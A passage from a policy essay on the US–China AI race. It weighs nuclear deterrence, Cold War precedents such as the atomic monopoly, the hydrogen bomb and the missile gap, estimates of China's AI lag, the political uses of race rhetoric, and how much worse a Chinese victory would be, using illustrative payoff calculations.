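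Some advocates describe how a technical lead could become lasting power. Aschenbrenner, as quoted by Amadori and colleagues, would wait until it was clear that America was going to win and then offer China a deal. America would promise not to interfere in Chinese affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence, and China would accept limits on building its own. Amodei wants democracies to form a coalition that shares chips among its members and denies them to others. He hopes membership will be so attractive that the whole world eventually joins. Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* suggests that a superintelligence might even manage a "bloodless regime change".

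Aschenbrenner's deal is the most detailed reply to Gwern, and it depends on Chinese leaders believing that they have already lost. They would have to give up the technology that might restore their position and trust a much stronger America to keep its word indefinitely. They might agree if the alternative were certain defeat, but if they could still threaten American cities, they could hold out for better terms.

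### Nuclear retaliation

Nuclear weapons limit what even a very powerful country can demand. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment said on the 80,000 Hours podcast in March 2026 that the outcome of a dispute between nuclear powers depends less on which side is stronger than on which is willing to run the greater risk of nuclear war. The American economy is around 15 times the size of Russia's, yet America can't make Russia give up something its leaders care about enough.

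This protection lasts as long as a state has a secure second strike, the ability to absorb a nuclear attack and still retaliate with devastating force. According to Lalwani, an attacker could remove that ability by destroying all of the rival's nuclear weapons at once, disabling the networks commanders use to order a launch, or building missile defences good enough to stop whatever survived.

Submarines are the greatest obstacle to destroying all of an enemy's nuclear weapons at once. Seawater blocks radar, the search area covers tens of millions of square miles, and modern nuclear submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with each other. AI might find them by combining faint signals from sonar, magnetic sensors and satellites, but the defender can jam sensors and play recordings of submarines through underwater speakers. The attacker also has to find every submarine at the same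 moment, because just one can carry as many as 200 warheads.

The networks may be more exposed. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) describes how a state might enter a confrontation without knowing that hackers had already compromised its systems. A government that feared this could make retaliation automatic. The Soviet Union's "dead hand" system is a precedent, and weaker states that were falling behind might find the approach appealing. Automatic retaliation would protect their deterrent but make an accidental war more likely.

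Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, makes the opposing case, arguing that a disarming strike has always been physically possible but too expensive. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, nobody can afford a complete defence. If AI cut the interceptor's cost to $100,000 while the rival still paid $1 million per missile, defence would become cheaper than attack. He thinks that by the mid-2030s a country with a large AI lead could afford tens of thousands of orbiting interceptors, satellites that spot submarines by radar and laser, and underwater drones to follow them.

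Pimpale's evidence doesn't quite support a tenfold fall in costs. At the two public rocket companies he examines, research and development makes up 28% to 48% of spending and administration another 21% or 22%. If AI did all of that work for free, total spending would fall by a factor of about two or three. The rest of the saving would have to come from production, and Pimpale has some reasons to expect it. For example, the star trackers that satellites use to find their orientation can cost over $100,000, although their parts may cost a few thousand. But welding, materials and launches would still cost money.

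Whether a lead lasts depends on how long weapons take to build as well as what they cost. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) notes that construction of the first of America's new Columbia-class submarines began in 2020 and should finish in 2031. If AI made such a submarine trackable, its owner could not replace it for a decade. But the attacker would also need years to put so many interceptors and satellites into orbit, and the country they were meant to disarm would see it happening. That country could add missiles or sabotage the attacker's AI projects, and it would have strong reason to do so early.

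Even then, a president would have to trust the system. Lalwani imagined telling one that an AI system knew with complete certainty where all of China's nuclear weapons were, and asked whether he would believe it. Tan gives a formula for how much confidence an attacker needs. Let π be the chance that a first strike disarms the rival, *V* the value of the prize and *D* the harm from retaliation if it fails. Ignoring the cost of the attack itself, the strike pays only if:

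*V* > *D* × (1 − π) / π

At a 90% chance of success, an attempt is worthwhile only if the gain from success is more than a ninth of the harm from failure. At 99%, the threshold falls to about a hundredth. A ninth of the harm from losing New York, Chicago and Los Angeles is still enormous, so the risk would probably deter anyone using an AI system that was right nine times out of ten.

Tan believes this restraint disappears in a race to AGI, because the model assumes that the winner dominates completely and the loser can't strike back. That assumption is the point in dispute. If China could still retaliate, an American attempt to dominate it would add a danger that waiting would avoid, and the size of the catastrophe would again affect the decision.

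### The American atomic monopoly

The United States once had a lead of more than three years in a transformative weapon. It tested an atomic bomb in July 1945, and the Soviet Union's first successful test came on 29 August 1949, according to the timeline in *Are you really in a race?* That monopoly lasted longer than the gap in Amodei's comparison and at least twice the 12 to 24 months that Anthropic hopes for.

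The United States dropped two atomic bombs on Japan in August 1945. After that, it used its nuclear monopoly mainly as a background threat to deter a Soviet invasion of Western Europe. The monopoly did not get Soviet troops out of Eastern Europe. The Soviet government rejected an American plan for international control of atomic energy in 1946 and blockaded West Berlin in 1948, when it still had no bomb of its own.

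Some Americans seriously discussed using the nuclear monopoly to create an unchallengeable world government, by threatening a first strike and carrying it out if necessary, according to the management magazine Dialogue Review. Astral Codex Ten reports that the mathematician John von Neumann wanted to attack in 1947, and calls the idea psychotic even though it considers the logic sound.

It isn't clear that an attack would have worked. America had about a dozen bombs in 1947 and would have had to fly them past Soviet air defences. One participant in KatjaGrace's discussion pointed out that the Soviet Union had recovered from losing much of its territory, army and industry to Germany in 1941 and 1942. He thought losing a few cities would only have encouraged the Soviets to overrun the rest of Europe.

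A contributor to *The abruptness of nuclear weapons*, a discussion on LessWrong, guesses that America held back because killing millions of people without the excuse of self-defence would have been politically unacceptable. He concludes that whether a lead is a decisive strategic advantage depends partly on its holder's values. In 1948, a ruthless government might have had such an advantage with the same bombs that gave Truman only a bargaining position. Someone who expects Beijing to be more ruthless than Washington could therefore fear a Chinese lead more than they value an American one of equal size.

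The American nuclear monopoly ended sooner than most American officials expected, partly because spies inside the Manhattan Project gave the Soviet Union the design of the plutonium bomb. The American government tried to keep its advantage by building a much larger stockpile. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) recounts that much of the gap had nevertheless closed by the early 1960s, and that American policy turned to mutual deterrence.

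AI might turn out differently from the atomic bomb. The bomb took years to produce in quantity, whereas a developer can immediately run a new model on all its chips. AI could also help design better AI. And Truman could do very little with the bomb short of mass killing, while the holder of a superintelligence might have many milder options, such as disabling a rival's data centres without hurting anybody. A leader with those options would be more likely to use its advantage.

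Other differences make AI look less decisive. China has hundreds of nuclear weapons today, whereas the Soviet Union had none in 1945. Soviet engineers still had to build reactors and produce plutonium after spies obtained drawings, while a thief who copies a model's weights has a finished product. A lead in AI could be more useful than the atomic monopoly but end much sooner.

### If victory is partial or temporary

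Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum lower the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3, the same as for mutual restraint, because of their doubts about domination. They had already lowered the payoff for mutual racing from 2 to 1 because of the dangers.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Own side holds back** | 3 | 0 |
| **Own side races** | 3 | 1 |

They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. But in this table a side that races never does worse than one that holds back, and it does better if the rival races, so a nervous government would still race. Their argument supports a bigger change to the payoffs than they make. If the winner can't dominate, holding back alone is less harmful too, so its payoff should rise above 0. If that payoff exceeds 1, holding back is the better reply even to a rival who races.

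Whether racing makes sense depends on how likely permanent dominance is. In the earlier illustrative example, racing raised the chance of domestic victory by 25 percentage points and the chance of catastrophe by 15, so it was worthwhile only if the rival's victory was worth less than 0.625 times one's own. Suppose an American adviser values permanent American dominance at 1, permanent Chinese dominance at 0.2, a temporary American lead at 0.9, and a temporary Chinese lead at 0.8.

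If she thinks either winner would have a 50% chance of making its lead permanent, an American victory is worth 0.95 to her and a Chinese victory 0.5. The ratio of the Chinese value to the American one is 0.53, so she should recommend racing. If she puts the chance at 25%, an American victory is worth 0.925 and a Chinese victory 0.65. The ratio is then 0.70, and she should recommend restraint. Her recommendation should change from restraint to racing when the chance rises above about 36%.

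The chance that all four steps happen can easily be lower than that. If she gives each step a 70% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the chance of all four is 24%. At 80% for each step, it is 41%, and she should race. Someone who expects AI to improve itself very quickly will give the later steps higher odds. Much of the argument about China is therefore about the speed of AI research.

Advocates of racing can reply that an ordinary military edge is still worth having. Better cyber defences would protect power stations and hospitals, and better drones might deter Beijing from attacking Taiwan. By the adviser's own figures, a temporary American lead is worth 0.1 more than a temporary Chinese one.

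That edge justifies some risk, but much less than domination would. If neither side could make its lead permanent, a policy that raised the chance of an American victory by 25 percentage points would justify at most about 3 extra percentage points of catastrophe risk, compared with the 15 in the illustration. The edge would also expire, and the United States would have to take further risks to renew it. Protecting American models from theft would lengthen the lead without making anyone hurry, so it would be worth doing whether or not the lead could become permanent.

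## Whether the rival would get there anyway

Advocates of racing often answer objections with some version of "if we don't build it, they will", such as Bessent's "China won't pause". This is a claim about what China would do if the United States held back. If it is true, American restraint can't prevent the technology from being built and can only affect who has it first.

For the claim to hold, China must be trying to build the technology and able to do so, and American behaviour must make little difference to whether it tries or succeeds. People argue a great deal about the first condition but usually take the second for granted.

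A moderate error in estimating the rival's chances can change the advice. In the illustrative example, the adviser who valued a Chinese victory at only 0.2 gave China a 55% chance of winning under restraint, and she preferred racing by 0.63 to 0.46. Suppose China's chance was really 33%, and the United States would have stayed ahead in the other 22% of cases. Restraint then scores 0.57 + (0.33 × 0.2), or about 0.64, and narrowly beats racing. So even someone who dreads a Chinese victory should change her mind if she has overestimated China's chance by 22 percentage points, and governments have made much larger mistakes than that about their rivals.

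### The German bomb

The chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann discovered nuclear fission in Berlin in December 1938. Germany also had Werner Heisenberg, one of the best physicists in the world. It had just seized uranium mines in Czechoslovakia, and in 1940 it captured a Norwegian plant that made heavy water, which is useful in reactors. In August 1939, Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt that a bomb might be possible. The refugee scientists behind the letter were right to fear a German bomb.

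German scientists investigated building an atomic bomb, but early in 1942 the German army decided that one could not be ready in time to affect the war and gave up control of the research. The work continued on a small scale, mostly aimed at building a reactor. In the same year the US Army took over the American project, which employed more than 100,000 people at its height. The Allies spent the next two years trying to build a bomb before Germany did, even though Germany had stopped trying to build one.

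In November 1944, an American intelligence mission called Alsos entered Strasbourg behind the advancing troops. Its chief scientist, Samuel Goudsmit, read papers that the physicist Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker had left there and concluded that Germany had no bomb and was nowhere near having one.

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist at Los Alamos, had joined the project because he thought only an Allied bomb could deter Hitler from using a German one. When he learned late in 1944 that the Germans had given up their bomb project, he no longer had a reason to stay, and he left on Christmas Eve. Historians usually describe him as the only scientist to quit for reasons of conscience. The project continued without the fear of Germany that had started it. He later wrote that the colleagues who stayed most often said they were curious to see whether the bomb would work, while others hoped it would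 save American lives in the war with Japan.

The fear was reasonable, since nobody in 1939 could have ruled out a German bomb and the consequences of wrongly ruling it out would have been appalling. But the Allies took too long to check. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) recommends that any government-led AGI project spend heavily on finding out how far China has got, for instance by using electricity-grid data to track data centres' power use. Such checks are useful only if the results can change policy, and Rotblat's colleagues carried on even after learning that Germany was not close to a bomb.

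### The hydrogen bomb

After the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949, some American scientists and officials wanted a crash programme to build a hydrogen bomb, which could be hundreds of times more powerful. The General Advisory Committee, a panel of scientists chaired by Robert Oppenheimer, met at the end of October and unanimously advised against it. Six of the eight members present thought the United States should never build such a bomb, which might become "a weapon of genocide". The other two, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, wanted to invite other countries to join a pledge not to develop it. They thought the United States could probably detect a test by any country that broke the pledge.

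The six considered the argument that the Russians might build the hydrogen bomb anyway. They replied that an American programme would not deter the Russians from trying, and that if the Russians used one, the United States could retaliate about as effectively with its large stock of atomic bombs.

President Truman overruled the committee on 31 January 1950. According to people at the meeting, he asked whether the Russians could do it, and when told they could, he said that in that case there was no choice.

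Truman's advisers were right that the Soviet Union would build a hydrogen bomb anyway. Soviet physicists had worked on the theory since 1946, and Andrei Sakharov had joined a hydrogen bomb group in 1948. Sakharov wrote in his memoirs that nothing could have dissuaded Stalin, and that Stalin would have taken American restraint for a trick or weakness. His testimony deserves a lot of weight because he later campaigned against the arms race. The United States tested a hydrogen device in November 1952. The Soviet Union tested a smaller bomb that got part of its energy from fusion in August 1953, and a full hydrogen bomb in November 1955.

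American conduct may still have affected the pace. On 26 February 1950, less than four weeks after Truman announced his decision, the Soviet government ordered its scientists to build a hydrogen bomb. Herbert York, the first director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, argued in 1976 that the United States could safely have waited. It had tested an ordinary fission bomb of about 500 kilotons in November 1952, more powerful than the device the Soviets tested the following year, and could have built a hydrogen bomb soon after seeing the Soviets test one. If York is right, Truman was wrong to think he had no choice, even though he was correct about the Russians.

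### The missile gap

The Soviet Union tested an intercontinental missile in August 1957 and launched the Sputnik satellite two months later. In 1958, American intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviets could have 100 such missiles in service in 1960 and 500 in 1961 or, at the latest, 1962. The agencies had little evidence of how many missiles Soviet factories were making, so they based their estimate on Soviet production capacity. Nikita Khrushchev encouraged the overestimate by boasting that his country was turning out missiles like sausages, and John F. Kennedy campaigned on the "missile gap" in 1960.

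Satellite photographs disproved the missile gap. In September 1961, US intelligence agencies lowered their estimate of Soviet launchers to between 10 and 25. The actual number in service was about four, and the United States had more. Khrushchev could have built hundreds of missiles but decided to wait for a better design.

The Air Force, which stood to receive most of the new American missiles, had consistently produced the highest estimates of the Soviet force, while the Army and Navy produced the lowest. Kennedy's government went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles even though the gap had turned out to favour the United States. The Soviet Union, now far behind, built enough missiles to overtake the United States around 1970. The American build-up was probably one reason, though historians disagree about how much it mattered.

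American officials have also underestimated Soviet weapons programmes. On 20 September 1949, three weeks after the Soviets tested their first atomic bomb, the Central Intelligence Agency gave mid-1953 as the most likely date for that test. During the 1960s its estimates of future Soviet missile forces were repeatedly too low. President Nixon gave up biological weapons in 1969, and both countries signed a treaty banning them in 1972, but the Soviet Union secretly kept an enormous biological weapons programme running for the next two decades.

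The record therefore doesn't justify dismissing such fears. But in the German and missile cases, officials knew roughly what the rival could do and wrongly assumed that it was doing it. Most of the public evidence about Chinese AI is also about what China can do rather than what it is doing.

### How far behind China is

The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* reports on tests by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body. CAISI called DeepSeek V4 Pro the most capable Chinese model yet, but found it closer to OpenAI's older GPT-5 than to the newer American models DeepSeek had compared it with. NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* describes a study by Britain's AI Security Institute that compared Chinese open-weight models with earlier American ones, on cyber tasks only. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low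 6%* (2026) cites Bloomberg Intelligence analysts, who measure the gap as a percentage of performance.

The table adds an estimate from *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* by Alvin Graylin, who has spent 35 years building technology businesses in China for American companies. It also includes one figure from *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), published in the Chinese state newspaper China Daily, and another from Ahmed's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (2026).

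| Who gives the figure | When in 2026 | Gap | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | Spring | About 8 months | Widening |
| Graylin | Spring | 2 to 3 months | Narrowing from 12 to 14 months |
| Bloomberg Intelligence | June | 6% | Narrowing from 9% in May |
| AI Security Institute | July | 4 to 7 months | Narrowing from 6 to 10 months |
| China Daily | October | About 3% | Narrowing |
| Ahmed | November | Up to 9 months | Widening |

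The gap between two countries' test scores can shrink even when the lag in months stays the same. Suppose a Chinese developer stays exactly six months behind an American one. While the American model's score rises by two points a month, the gap is 12 points. Once that score nears 100 and rises by only half a point a month, the gap is three points, though the lag is still six months. A record-low gap in scores may therefore mean only that the tests have become too easy.

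The date of measurement also matters, because Chinese labs look closest in the weeks after a release. Moonshot's Kimi K3 ranked third in the world on the Artificial Analysis index just after its release in July, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). By mid-September, newer American models had pushed it down to ninth. The Decoder notes that the gap on the same index has stayed roughly constant over time, whereas CAISI reports a widening gap and Bloomberg a narrowing one.

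Most of the estimates given in months put America's lead at four to nine, so Graylin's two to three is probably too low. None of the figures puts China ahead. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI, describes asking people in Washington how large a lead would be enough for America to slow down. Nobody had a clear answer. Qian thinks many claims that China is catching up come from mistaking ambitions for achievements, or a few impressive examples for the whole industry.

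### Could China take the lead?

China could be close behind and still not get there alone. American firms control about seven times as much AI computing power as Chinese ones, and Chinese developers complain about the shortage. At a debate reported by IT Brief New Zealand, Lindsay Gorman of the German Marshall Fund quoted DeepSeek's chief executive as saying that the company's problem had never been money but bans on advanced chips. Most Chinese developers are also short of money by American standards. Zhipu has raised around $2 billion in total, while Microsoft alone has put $13 billion into OpenAI, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*.

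Another question is how much Chinese labs depend on American models. China's Commerce Ministry called the US agencies' accusation of large-scale distillation groundless and said many AI companies use the technique. Graylin points out that researchers in China publish over 40% of the world's AI papers, so copying can't explain most of their progress.

Copying helps a follower catch up, but it can't take the follower past the model it copies. If the agencies' accusation is right and American developers paused, Chinese labs might catch up within months, but they would then have to advance through their own research, with far fewer chips. If Graylin is right, they would lose much less from the pause. So American officials who stress how much China copies weaken the argument that China would build superintelligence anyway.

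### What China is trying to do

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at the University of Cambridge, disputes the idea that China is racing for AGI. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* quotes his conclusion that this narrative "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". In The Wire China, he and the independent researcher Kristy Loke argue that most of China's influential policy advisers don't expect AGI soon and see today's methods as a promising step that probably won't be enough. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke find no sign of a Chinese Manhattan Project, and think the real race to AGI is among American companies.

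Official Chinese plans support his view. Transformer reports that the AI+ Initiative, the most comprehensive statement of national AI strategy, doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence. It aims to get AI into existing industries to help the economy and cope with an ageing population. The Five-Year Plan released in March 2026 says only that China will "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". China's main economic planning body compares AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet, technologies that spread over decades and never gave one country permanent control. The government also hasn't tried to pool the country's scarce chips in one project, as a serious state programme would need to.

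Beijing's treatment of foreign chips suggests the same thing. After Washington allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chip to China, Beijing required Chinese companies to get approval before buying any. Graylin cites remarks by the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, suggesting that Chinese companies had bought none by spring 2026. A government that thought AGI was close and would decide everything would surely have taken the chips, but one that wanted to protect Huawei's market and avoid depending on a supplier Washington could cut off might well refuse them. It is harder to tell whether Beijing is uninterested in AGI or is pursuing it slowly on Chinese hardware.

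There is also some evidence for a race, though it is thinner. In 2017 the Chinese government set a goal of leading the world in AI by 2030. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI. Amadori and colleagues cite the Bank of China's announcement of a one-trillion-yuan investment. They also cite a Reuters report that Chinese authorities told AI leaders to avoid travelling to the United States, which suggests that the authorities regard the research as a state secret. In her introduction to a Chinese essay on AI strategy, the analyst Rebecca Arcesati describes Xi Jinping's belief that AI can fix all the country's problems as "no less messianic" than the American pursuit of superintelligence.

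Leaders might also hide what they want, but a secret programme would still need enormous numbers of chips and a great deal of electricity, and foreign analysts look for both. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* notes evidence that Western observers have tended to overestimate Chinese AI progress.

On the public evidence, the Chinese state is not racing to build AGI. But the premise that China would get there anyway doesn't depend on a state effort. Chinese companies that want AGI are less than a year behind American ones, and a government that merely wants useful AI has no reason to stop them. If American companies stopped advancing indefinitely, a Chinese company would probably pass them eventually. Ó hÉigeartaigh's work is a stronger objection to the claim that America has no time to spare than to the claim that China would eventually build AGI.

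Chinese policy could also change. Aschenbrenner predicted in 2024 that the Communist Party would "wake up" to AGI. Graylin describes China's companies as fierce competitors, not a unified force, and says neither government knew much about DeepSeek's advances before January 2025. Yet he accepts that the state can direct them when it sees a critical national interest, and notes that it has recently pushed leading labs to adapt their models to Chinese chips. Whether it goes further may depend partly on what Washington does.

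### Who promoted the race story

American companies have used the Chinese threat to ask for money and oppose regulation since well before Chinese models were any good. In 2017 Sam Altman warned American intelligence officials of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said his company needed billions of public dollars to match it. One official later concluded that the claim was "just being used as a sales pitch". In 2018, after a scandal over the misuse of Facebook users' data, Mark Zuckerberg warned the Senate that restricting technologies such as facial recognition would leave America behind China.

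Transformer gives these examples and many later ones. In January 2025, Alexandr Wang, then head of the defence contractor Scale AI, took out a full-page newspaper advertisement telling Trump that "America Must Win the AI War". His company had received a $249 million Pentagon deal in 2022. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website claiming that a Californian bill on safety testing would "let China take the lead on AI". OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its comments on the Action Plan and cited it to support every proposal.

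Politicians of both parties adopted the language. At a Senate hearing in May 2025, the Republican Ted Cruz said "America has to beat China in the AI race" and the Democrat Maria Cantwell said "we want to win against China", according to *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025). Altman, testifying at the same hearing, asked for "sensible regulation that does not slow us down". The AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* calls the arms-race framing "a critical asset for US AI firms" because it wins them government patronage.

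People use competition with China to argue for opposite policies. Anthropic cites it as a reason to stop chip sales, whereas Nvidia, which sells the chips, argues that America "wins" by sharing its technology with the world. When Kimi K3 appeared, David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, took it as a sign that the United States must avoid excessive regulation. After DeepSeek's success in 2025, by contrast, several analysts concluded that America should tighten export controls instead of speeding up its own work.

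None of this shows that the story is false. The Air Force, which wanted more missiles, was wrong about the Soviet Union, but Leo Szilard, who drafted Einstein's letter and wanted support for his own line of research, was right that a bomb was possible. The Chinese Manhattan Project that Altman described in 2017 seems to have been imaginary, but his broader point that China would become a serious competitor has held up. Many advocates are sincere, as even the *Transformer* article concedes, and officials may have intelligence they can't publish.

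Altman would have had a reason to warn of a Chinese programme whether or not one existed, so his warning alone is very weak evidence that one did. Officials should look for evidence from people who would have said something different if the facts were different. Examples include Sakharov's account of Stalin and the admission by DeepSeek's chief executive that he is short of chips.

The critics have interests too. Graylin made his career in business between the two countries. *Transformer* discloses that its main funder also supported research centres that shaped the Biden administration's China policy, although the article criticises that policy. *China Daily* and Anthropic both have reasons to describe the gap as small, *China Daily* out of national pride and Anthropic because it wants Washington to act.

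### The view from Beijing

Even if China isn't racing, American efforts to stay ahead might persuade it to start. Political scientists call the general problem a security dilemma. One state arms itself or restricts its rival to feel safe, the rival feels less safe and responds, and both end up worse off even if neither intended to attack. The problem is severe when outsiders can't distinguish defensive measures from offensive ones, as with a data centre, which looks the same whether it serves hospitals or hackers.

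Paul Triolo, who follows Chinese technology policy, writes in The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* that American officials in 2021 and 2022 were first concerned about anyone misusing advanced AI. They then focused on China, and the sweeping American export controls on chips of October 2022 aimed to slow it down. American officials could see those controls as keeping a dangerous weapon from a dangerous government, while Chinese officials saw a foreign power trying to hold back their economy.

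*Anger over Ascend guidance and "AI containment"* (Bishop, 2025) describes China's reaction when the US Commerce Department warned companies around the world about using Huawei's AI chips. Foreign Minister Wang Yi accused Washington of seeking "a complete blockade on China's chips". The Commerce Ministry said the United States was abusing export controls "to contain and suppress China", and threatened legal action against anyone who helped. Researchers at a think tank linked to the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency, wrote of a new era of American "AI containment".

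Beijing would object to the controls whatever it thought of them, so its spending and procurement are better evidence than its complaints. Chinese firms are building replacements for American chips, and the government is steering buyers towards them. Graylin puts the replacements one or two generations behind. According to Phenomenal World (2025), the American restrictions are at least as likely to have encouraged Chinese developers to innovate as to have held them back. DeepSeek's leaders say the bans hurt them, which makes the question hard to settle. The controls may slow Chinese labs now while giving China an industry that Washington can no longer cut off.

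The response may spread beyond chips. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes a "snowball effect" in which a China under pressure looks for leverage over the United States, possibly involving Taiwan. Language can also have an effect. The White House published its plan for "global dominance" while Samm Sacks, an American specialist in Chinese technology policy, was at an AI conference in Shanghai. A Chinese participant there said the plan's opening line made things very hard for people in China arguing for safety guardrails. If they lose that argument, American officials can cite Chinese recklessness as a reason to race.

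Chinese writers have their own version of adversary-win thinking. In September 2026 China's head of state security, Chen Yixin, warned that AI in the hands of hostile forces could threaten the country's political system, ideology and critical infrastructure. Anthropic makes much the same point about American infrastructure. Chen also accused "certain nations", meaning the United States, of using their advantage in AI to obstruct other countries' innovation.

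In *China's AI Strategy*, Di Dongsheng argues that Americans are chasing a machine "singularity" while fearing that China will reach it first, and he expects their investment bubble to burst. He advises China to use subsidies, loans and diplomatic pressure to get as many countries as possible to adopt Chinese AI, a strategy he compares to Mao's policy of encircling the cities from the countryside. Di wants China to win markets and influence in developing countries, so an American who assumes that every Chinese call for victory is about superintelligence would misread him.

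Beijing objected when Amodei argued, in an essay of 12 September 2026, for both slowing AI development and keeping the United States ahead. He wrote that "global pacing will require cooperation with China", but also that a Chinese lead would pose "grave danger" to the world, and he asked Washington to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment out of China. ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026) reports that a Foreign Ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, replied that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global governance of AI. The *Global Times* called the essay a "Cold War playbook".

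The Commerce Ministry went further and called it "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI". Stan (2026) observes in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* that the ministry was treating a company head's personal blog post as if it were White House policy. Trump had rejected Amodei's appeal the day before. American commentators make a similar mistake when they read one Chinese chief executive's ambitions as the Chinese state's plan.

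Some of the Chinese criticism was substantive. Xiang Ligang, a technology commentator, objected that Amodei accepts the need for China's cooperation while openly seeking to widen the American lead. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University noted that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute thinks each country mainly wants to stop the other from gaining a chokehold over its technology. She said the obvious question in Beijing was what cooperation on safety would look like if Washington kept restricting China's computing power.

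Amodei could answer that he has to persuade Americans first, and they will slow down only if they feel safely ahead. But he didn't persuade the president. The Korea Times' *Beijing bristles at AI executive's 'fearmongering' about China* (2026) reports that on the day of the Foreign Ministry's reply, Trump called efforts to slow AI down part of a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China eclipse the United States. The *Global Times* had already called the same proposal a scheme to contain China.

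## How much worse the rival's victory would be

Suppose Chinese companies would overtake American ones if the Americans stopped. How much the United States should risk to prevent that depends on *v*, the value of a Chinese victory on a scale where catastrophe is 0 and an American victory is 1. The two advisers in the earlier illustration set *v* at 0.2 and 0.7, on either side of the break-even value of 0.625, and neither gave a reason.

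### Bad for whom

After a Chinese victory, Americans would lose influence, wealth and security, and at worst their self-government. People in Taiwan, which Beijing claims, would probably lose more, and sooner. A farmer in Brazil might notice little change except in which country's apps and machines she used, unless the winner came to rule everyone.

In *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?* (2025), Tomás B. asks what his life would be like "as a non-citizen in each system" and sees no obvious reason to cheer for either. One non-American commenter thought the best argument for the United States was that somebody more ethical would replace Trump within four years.

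Chinese citizens are the hardest case. Amodei writes in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) that they are the most likely to suffer from AI-enabled repression and have no voice in their government's actions. A Chinese dissident who works in machine learning makes a similar point in *May I join this diaspora dissent community lol*, describing the zero-COVID lockdowns as an early experience of life under a government with such tools. But the Communist Party could repress its own people with models a year behind the best, and Amodei thinks this may be the default outcome within China. Only the repression that an American victory would prevent should lower *v*, because the rest would happen whoever won.

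The figures in this table are invented, apart from the population shares. Chinese citizens get a high figure because they would live under the same party either way.

| Standpoint | Share of world population | Illustrative *v* |
|---|---|---|
| Americans | 4% | 0.2 |
| Chinese citizens | 17% | 0.9 |
| Everyone else | 79% | 0.8 |

An adviser who counts only Americans should recommend racing. If she counts everyone equally and assumes that everyone has the same amount to lose from a catastrophe, the average is 0.79 and she should recommend restraint. She would have to count each American about eleven times as much as each foreigner to bring the average down to 0.625.

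Nearly everyone favours their own country to some degree, but that doesn't show that they should. The usual defence is that citizens share institutions and have obligations to one another, as members of a family do. In 1988 the political philosopher Robert Goodin argued more modestly that people everywhere have the same claim to protection, and that making each state responsible for its own citizens is a sensible way to divide the work. On his view, an American official should put Americans first for the same reason that a doctor should put her own patients first.

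Both defences justify helping one's own side more easily than they justify endangering others. A doctor may spend all her time on her own patients, but she may not put another doctor's patients at risk to treat her own. If racing raised the chance of catastrophe from 10% to 25%, Brazilians and Indians would also bear the extra 15 percentage points of risk, though they had no vote in the decision. Partiality can justify spending American money on American security, but to justify that extra risk, an official would need a reason that Brazilians could also accept, such as that a Chinese victory would be terrible for them and their descendants.

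### Autocracy that nobody can end

Amodei offers such a reason when he points out that there are limits to how inhumane the people who carry out an autocrat's orders will be. During the Soviet coup of August 1991, special forces refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed. But such refusals do not always protect people. In Beijing in 1989, General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the Tiananmen protesters. The army court-martialled him, and his troops advanced without him and shot civilians.

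Autocrats need people to carry out their orders, which limits how repressive they can be. Amodei argues that AI would remove this limit. Armed drones could follow every citizen. AI could interpret all of a country's communications and list everyone who disagrees with the government, even people who have never said so openly. Personal AI companions could shape their users' opinions over years, and an AI strategist could advise the ruler on how to use these tools. Amodei considers the Chinese Communist Party the greatest danger because it combines strong AI, autocracy and high-tech surveillance, though he also worries about democratic governments and AI companies.

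The party's conduct in Xinjiang, where most of China's Uyghurs live, is the best evidence of how it uses such tools, and strong evidence that it will use automated surveillance for mass repression. From 2017 it detained hundreds of thousands of people there, perhaps a million or more. The UN human rights office concluded in 2022 that this might amount to crimes against humanity. Human Rights Watch examined a police app in 2019 and found that the system behind it flagged people for things as ordinary as using too much electricity. Acting on the results still took a great many police, so Xinjiang is not yet evidence that machines can replace them. The researchers Adrian Zenz and James Leibold counted close to 100,000 security jobs that the region's authorities advertised in about a year.

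Amodei adds that the Chinese Communist Party exports surveillance technology to other autocracies. Steven Feldstein's 2019 index for the Carnegie Endowment found that Chinese companies supplied AI surveillance technology in 63 countries and American companies in 32. Some of the customers were democracies, and supplying a government with cameras gives China far less power than ruling that country would.

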